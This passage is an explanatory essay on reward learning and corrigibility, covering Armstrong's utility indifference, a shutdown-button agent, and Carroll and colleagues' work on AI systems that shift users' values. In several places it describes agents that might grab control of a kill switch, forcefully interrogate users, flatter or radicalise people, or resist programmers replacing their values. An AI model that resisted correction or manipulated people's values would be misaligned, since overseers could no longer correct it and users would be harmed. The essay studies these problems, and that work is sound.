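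Everitt and colleagues also discuss a more direct approach, where the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. The agent would visit the user to learn more and would ignore data it knew to be unreliable. But it never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how the evidence relates to that function. The designers have to specify the relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative.

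Neither approach stops the agent from wanting more information. An agent that can't change the answer may still try to get it sooner, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a less demanding repair that makes a process unriggable without making it uninfluenceable. After each action, they add a correction that cancels any shift in the expected reward function. Suppose the default action always leads to the banker's reward function, while another action leads to the banker's or the doctor's with equal probability. After the correction, the second action leads to either 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's, or half the banker's plus half the doctor's. These average to the banker's function, as required. But the first penalises success as a doctor, which neither original function did.

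All these repairs conflict with designers' usual wish to be able to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what those people do. To avoid this, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Reward function learning* suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting for other advantages, and that researchers should try to measure and limit it.

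An uninfluenceable learning process also needs a fact for the agent to learn. In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, its author argues that when an AI system asks someone about their preferences, the system and the person both learn about those preferences, and the person also forms new ones. The author thinks that nobody can cleanly separate these three effects, and that forming new preferences is unavoidable and a route to manipulation. In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter similarly argues that people's values about the long-run future don't exist until they have reflected on them. Another replies that those values must already be implicit in how the person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded.

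If the first commenter is right, designers can still make the process uninfluenceable by choosing a default, such as what the person would conclude after a month of thinking alone. But that process wouldn't discover what the person already values, and a different default could give a different, equally faithful result. The person's values may also keep changing after the agent starts work, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls the person's own reward function "uninfluenceable" if it would develop the same way whatever the AI system did.

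## Indifferent agents and agents that serve changing human values

Designers could also stop an agent from steering its values by making sure it has nothing to gain by doing so. The idea began as a way to control a dangerous system. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI system if it misbehaves. A capable system would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off. Armstrong later adapted the idea to agents whose values change.

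### Compensation for a change of values

An earlier post by Armstrong, *Proper value learning through indifference*, starts with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that money does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity, the donor can switch to Oxfam without losing anything by their own values, since £10 for Oxfam makes up for the missing £1. Armstrong proposes that designers similarly compensate an artificial agent for a change of values by adding a constant to its utility function.

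The constant is easy to get wrong. Armstrong first considered compensating the agent for what it would lose as measured by its old values, but this fails if the new utility function is the old one minus 10. The agent will act as before, so it gets no compensation, yet its score falls by 10. It would therefore sacrifice up to 10 points to prevent a change that doesn't affect its behavior.

In the corrected version, an agent maximizes u until its designers send a signal telling it to maximize v. The signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Let u→v mean that the signal gets through and u→u that the process blocks it. Before the signal, the agent maximizes u + C, where C is a constant left over from any earlier switches. Afterwards it maximizes

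U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

The subtracted term is the score the agent expects under v if it switches. The added term is the score it would expect under u if the process blocked the signal. Suppose C is 0, and the agent expects to score 10 under u without the switch and 3 under v with it. The corrections add 10 − 3 = 7, so it expects a total of 10 either way. If it could arrange to score 50 under v, the corrections would come to −40 and the total would still be 10.

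The agent therefore has no reason to block or hasten the signal, to influence which new values it gets, or to prepare for them. Its actions before the switch affect its total only through E(u | u→u), so it maximizes that. Armstrong proves that it will act as if u were going to last forever, even when it knows that the switch is coming. If it can gain 5 by u now or 6 after the switch, but not both, it will wait for the 6 and then never collect it, because after the switch it will no longer want it.

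The indifferent agent is a naive chooser by design. The naive potential addict knew that the drug would change them but didn't use this knowledge, whereas the indifferent agent's utility function makes such knowledge useless to it. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter argues that the designers might as well make the agent almost certain that its values will never change. Armstrong replies that his agent's beliefs are accurate, but it can't gain by acting on them. A trader could exploit the indifferent agent and the falsely certain one in the same way, but the difference may matter for safety, since giving a powerful system false beliefs could have unpredictable effects.

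### What indifference costs

Suppose an indifferent agent will switch from u to v overnight. It owns a sculpture that is worth 0 under u and 100 under v, and each dollar is worth 1 under both. A dealer offers to buy the sculpture today for one cent and sell it back tomorrow for $99.

| What the agent does | What it ends with | Worth by u | Worth by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell | Sculpture | 0 | 100 |
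| Sells and doesn't buy back | One cent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sells and buys back | Sculpture, less $98.99 | −98.99 | 1.01 |

The agent sells because it chooses as if it were going to keep u, and an agent that was going to keep u would rather have the cent. Tomorrow it buys the sculpture back, because buying gives it a utility of 1.01 and not buying gives it 0.01. It ends up 98.99 worse off by both utility functions than if it had refused to sell. A sophisticated agent would turn down the cent even if it cared only about u, because it would foresee paying the $99.

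The agent hasn't lost anything as measured by U. If it keeps the sculpture, its total after the switch is 100 − 100 + 0 = 0. If it sells the sculpture and buys it back, its total is 1.01 − 1.01 + 0.01 = 0.01. But the designers wanted the agent to serve u and then v, and it has done worse by both than it could have. One could argue that the dealer hasn't exploited it, since the agent really maximizes U, but the corrections are only numbers in U, and the dealer still has the money.

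Anyone who controls the signal could repeat the trick by switching the agent's values back and forth, each time buying whatever its current values ignore. The agent wouldn't pay to stop them, but this also means nobody can sell it protection from a change in its values. The sophisticated owner of the painting and the nobleman would both pay for that protection, but an indifferent agent in either position wouldn't, as long as the change came through the process its designers had specified.

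Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, proves a similar result about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button, with corrections much like Armstrong's. The paper proves that before the agent knows whether anyone will press the button, it will accept any loss in shutdown utility, however large, for even the smallest gain in normal utility. For example, an agent writing software for construction machinery wouldn't accept even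 a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Armstrong concedes that his own agent might likewise fail to preserve the mechanism for updating its values.

The agent in *Corrigibility* can also waste effort on what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin will be tossed, and the agent's normal function assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button stays unpressed. The corrections make the case where it is pressed worth 10 as well. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5 in expected value to build the arm, although the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

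A trader could profit even more from another design. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes an agent that always gives its normal function a weight of 75 percent and its shutdown function a weight of 25 percent, so it plans as though the button had a 25 percent chance of being pressed, whatever the real chance. If this agent buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses, it acts as if the ticket had a 75 percent chance of winning. Suppose the ticket has a one in a million chance of paying $100, and money counts equally under both functions. The agent would pay up to $75 for a ticket worth a hundredth of a cent.

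Arbital also describes an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein to Armstrong's original proposal. The corrections depend on what the agent expects, so they change over time. If the agent plans with today's corrections, it will disagree with its later selves, who will use different ones. If it plans with the corrections its later selves will use, a larger correction will make up for any loss it causes, as measured by the second utility function, so it will ignore that function completely. The agent that sold its sculpture for a cent planned in this second way.

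Simple learning algorithms can show the same contrast between naive and sophisticated planning. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that someone can interrupt by forcing them to do nothing for a few rounds. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best action available in it, as if it would always be free to take that action, so it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions and might start work that an interruption will waste. SARSA, a related algorithm, values a situation by what the agent actually went on to do, so the agent may learn to avoid situations that lead to an interruption, even if it gives up some reward by doing so.

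In *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong explains that an indifferent agent accepts changes to its values but has no motive to learn, whereas an agent that is uncertain about its values will protect the learning process. Designers could add a separate desire to learn. This would disturb the agent's indifference, but Armstrong thinks they could measure the effects precisely.

### Serving someone whose values change

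An AI system whose own values are fixed can still cause a dominated sequence of choices if it serves a person whose values change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system's actions affect the state of the world, and a single reward function scores each step. The dynamic version also includes the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

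In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each at 100. Suppose he scores doing nothing at 0 in either state. Three showings are then worth −300 by his original values and 300 by his new ones. If each showing counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total will convert him if it has at least three steps, while a system that maximizes the total by his final values will convert him even if it has only one.

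Neither system has chosen a dominated sequence, because Bob's original values favour doing nothing and his new ones favour the showings. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. They argue that we can't tell from the mathematics which reward function should count, since a different story with the same numbers could make the influence seem desirable.

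A small change to the example produces a loss by both sets of values. Suppose an assistant gives a user either plain or flattering advice in each of three sessions. The user would score plain advice at 5 and flattering advice at 4. One flattering session makes the user permanently easier to please, raising these scores to 50 and 49. They prefer plain advice by 1 point both before and after the change. But a system that maximizes the total score, with each session scored by the user's values at the time, will flatter them once and then give plain advice, for a total of 4 + 50 + 50 = 104 instead of 15. By both the original and the changed reward functions, the user is 1 point worse off than if they had received plain advice throughout.

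The user's loss could also take the form of a fee. If the flattering session were otherwise as good as the plain one, the system would accept any fee below 90 on the user's behalf, since 5 + 50 + 50 − 90 = 15. Carroll and colleagues note that maximizing reward at each moment can lead a system away from a policy that every reward function ranks best.

They compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. The table applies these to Bob, to the user who might be flattered, and to a system that manages the nobleman's donations. The nobleman's politics will change no matter what the system does. Each donation is worth 30 by the values that favour it and −130 by the others.

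| Objective | Whose values score each step | Converts Bob? | Flatters the user? | Donations it makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes | Right only |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | No | Left only |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that moment without the system | No | No | Both |
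| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No | Both |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | No | No | Both |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Only if they choose the conspiracy theorist's | No | One side only |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person might have | No | No | Neither |

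ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if, under every reward function, it scores at least as high as having the system do nothing. The system must then choose a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy outscores under one reward function without scoring lower under another.

Initial reward corresponds to judging by present values, and final reward to judging by later ones. Real-time reward uses both, but evaluates each moment only by the values held at that moment. It therefore counts the nobleman's two donations as 30 + 30 = 60, although together they are worth −100 by either set of values. Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward have the same flaw. Pettigrew's average uses each self's evaluation of the whole series, so it would never favour making both donations. But with equal weights on the user's original and later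 selves, it would favour flattery, since (14 + 149)/2 = 81.5 is more than 15.

Initial reward, privileged reward and ParetoUD avoid dominated sequences in general, not just in these cases, because the first two evaluate everything with one unchanging reward function and ParetoUD excludes any policy that scores worse than another under every reward function. But they have other faults. For example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, initial reward favours showing him conspiracy theories forever. It would even favour converting him back if he changed his mind. A therapy chatbot with this objective might encourage a client's unhealthy habits of thought because the client endorsed them at the start.

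Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone's values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial values will encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing, even though he will then score every step −10. This result isn't dominated, because it is what he originally wanted. Privileged reward can have the same effect, and it requires the designers to decide which values are correct.

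Objectives that avoid influence more strictly may allow very little help. Carroll and colleagues find that under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. ParetoUD allows influence that is desirable under every reward function, but in Bob's case its optimal policy is still to do nothing. Under natural shifts and constrained real-time reward, the agent also gives up on helping people improve their values beyond what they would have reached by themselves, though a tutor or therapist is often supposed to give that help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

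Looking only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead won't convert Bob, because the first showing loses 100 points and the gains come later. But it will show people clickbait, which scores well at first and then makes them lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks further ahead accounts for this loss of trust and avoids clickbait, but it also accounts for the gain from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be high enough after the change, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once it looks far enough ahead.

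Some existing systems have training objectives similar to the ones that reward influence. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count a click when the user makes it, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of answers they have already read, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers have documented both clickbait and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. We would expect both from these objectives, but neither shows that users end up worse off by all their values.

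### Whether capable systems will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales rejects one argument for the view, held by some writers, that the problem will disappear as AI systems become more capable. According to the argument, unless an agent maximizes expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss of something it values. Being exploitable probably interferes with acting competently, so highly capable systems are unlikely to be exploitable. The conclusion is that these systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.

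Its first premise is also controversial. *There are no coherence theorems* claims that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the premise some support.

Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't cover changes in values. Gustafsson's schemes exploit fixed preferences that break an axiom. The agent that sold its sculpture for a cent broke no axiom on either day. It maximized u on the first day and v on the second, and it lost because it switched. So showing that capable systems must satisfy the axioms at each moment wouldn't show that their values stay the same over time.

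One could extend the argument with the much stronger assumption that capable systems avoid every dominated sequence, whatever its cause. A capable system should be good at predicting its later choices, but the nobleman and the painting's owner predicted theirs correctly and still lost. To avoid such losses, a system would also need to bind itself without giving up much, keep to plans its later values oppose, or prevent its values from changing. An AI system that can modify its own code might be much better at these things than a person.

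That ability would both help and hinder the system's designers. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing almost any utility function has a reason to keep maximizing it, and so to resist programmers who want to replace that function. If the system avoids exploitation by preventing its values from changing, the programmers can't correct them. An uninfluenceable learning process would avoid this conflict, but only if the designers could specify a fact for the system to learn.

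Exploitability also interferes less with competence when there are few chances to exploit the agent. A system whose values change once a year, through a process its designers control, might lose little in practice. The designers of an indifferent agent could forbid it to sell anything valuable in the week before a switch. They would have to enforce the rule themselves, because by the agent's calculation, keeping the sculpture would lose it a cent.
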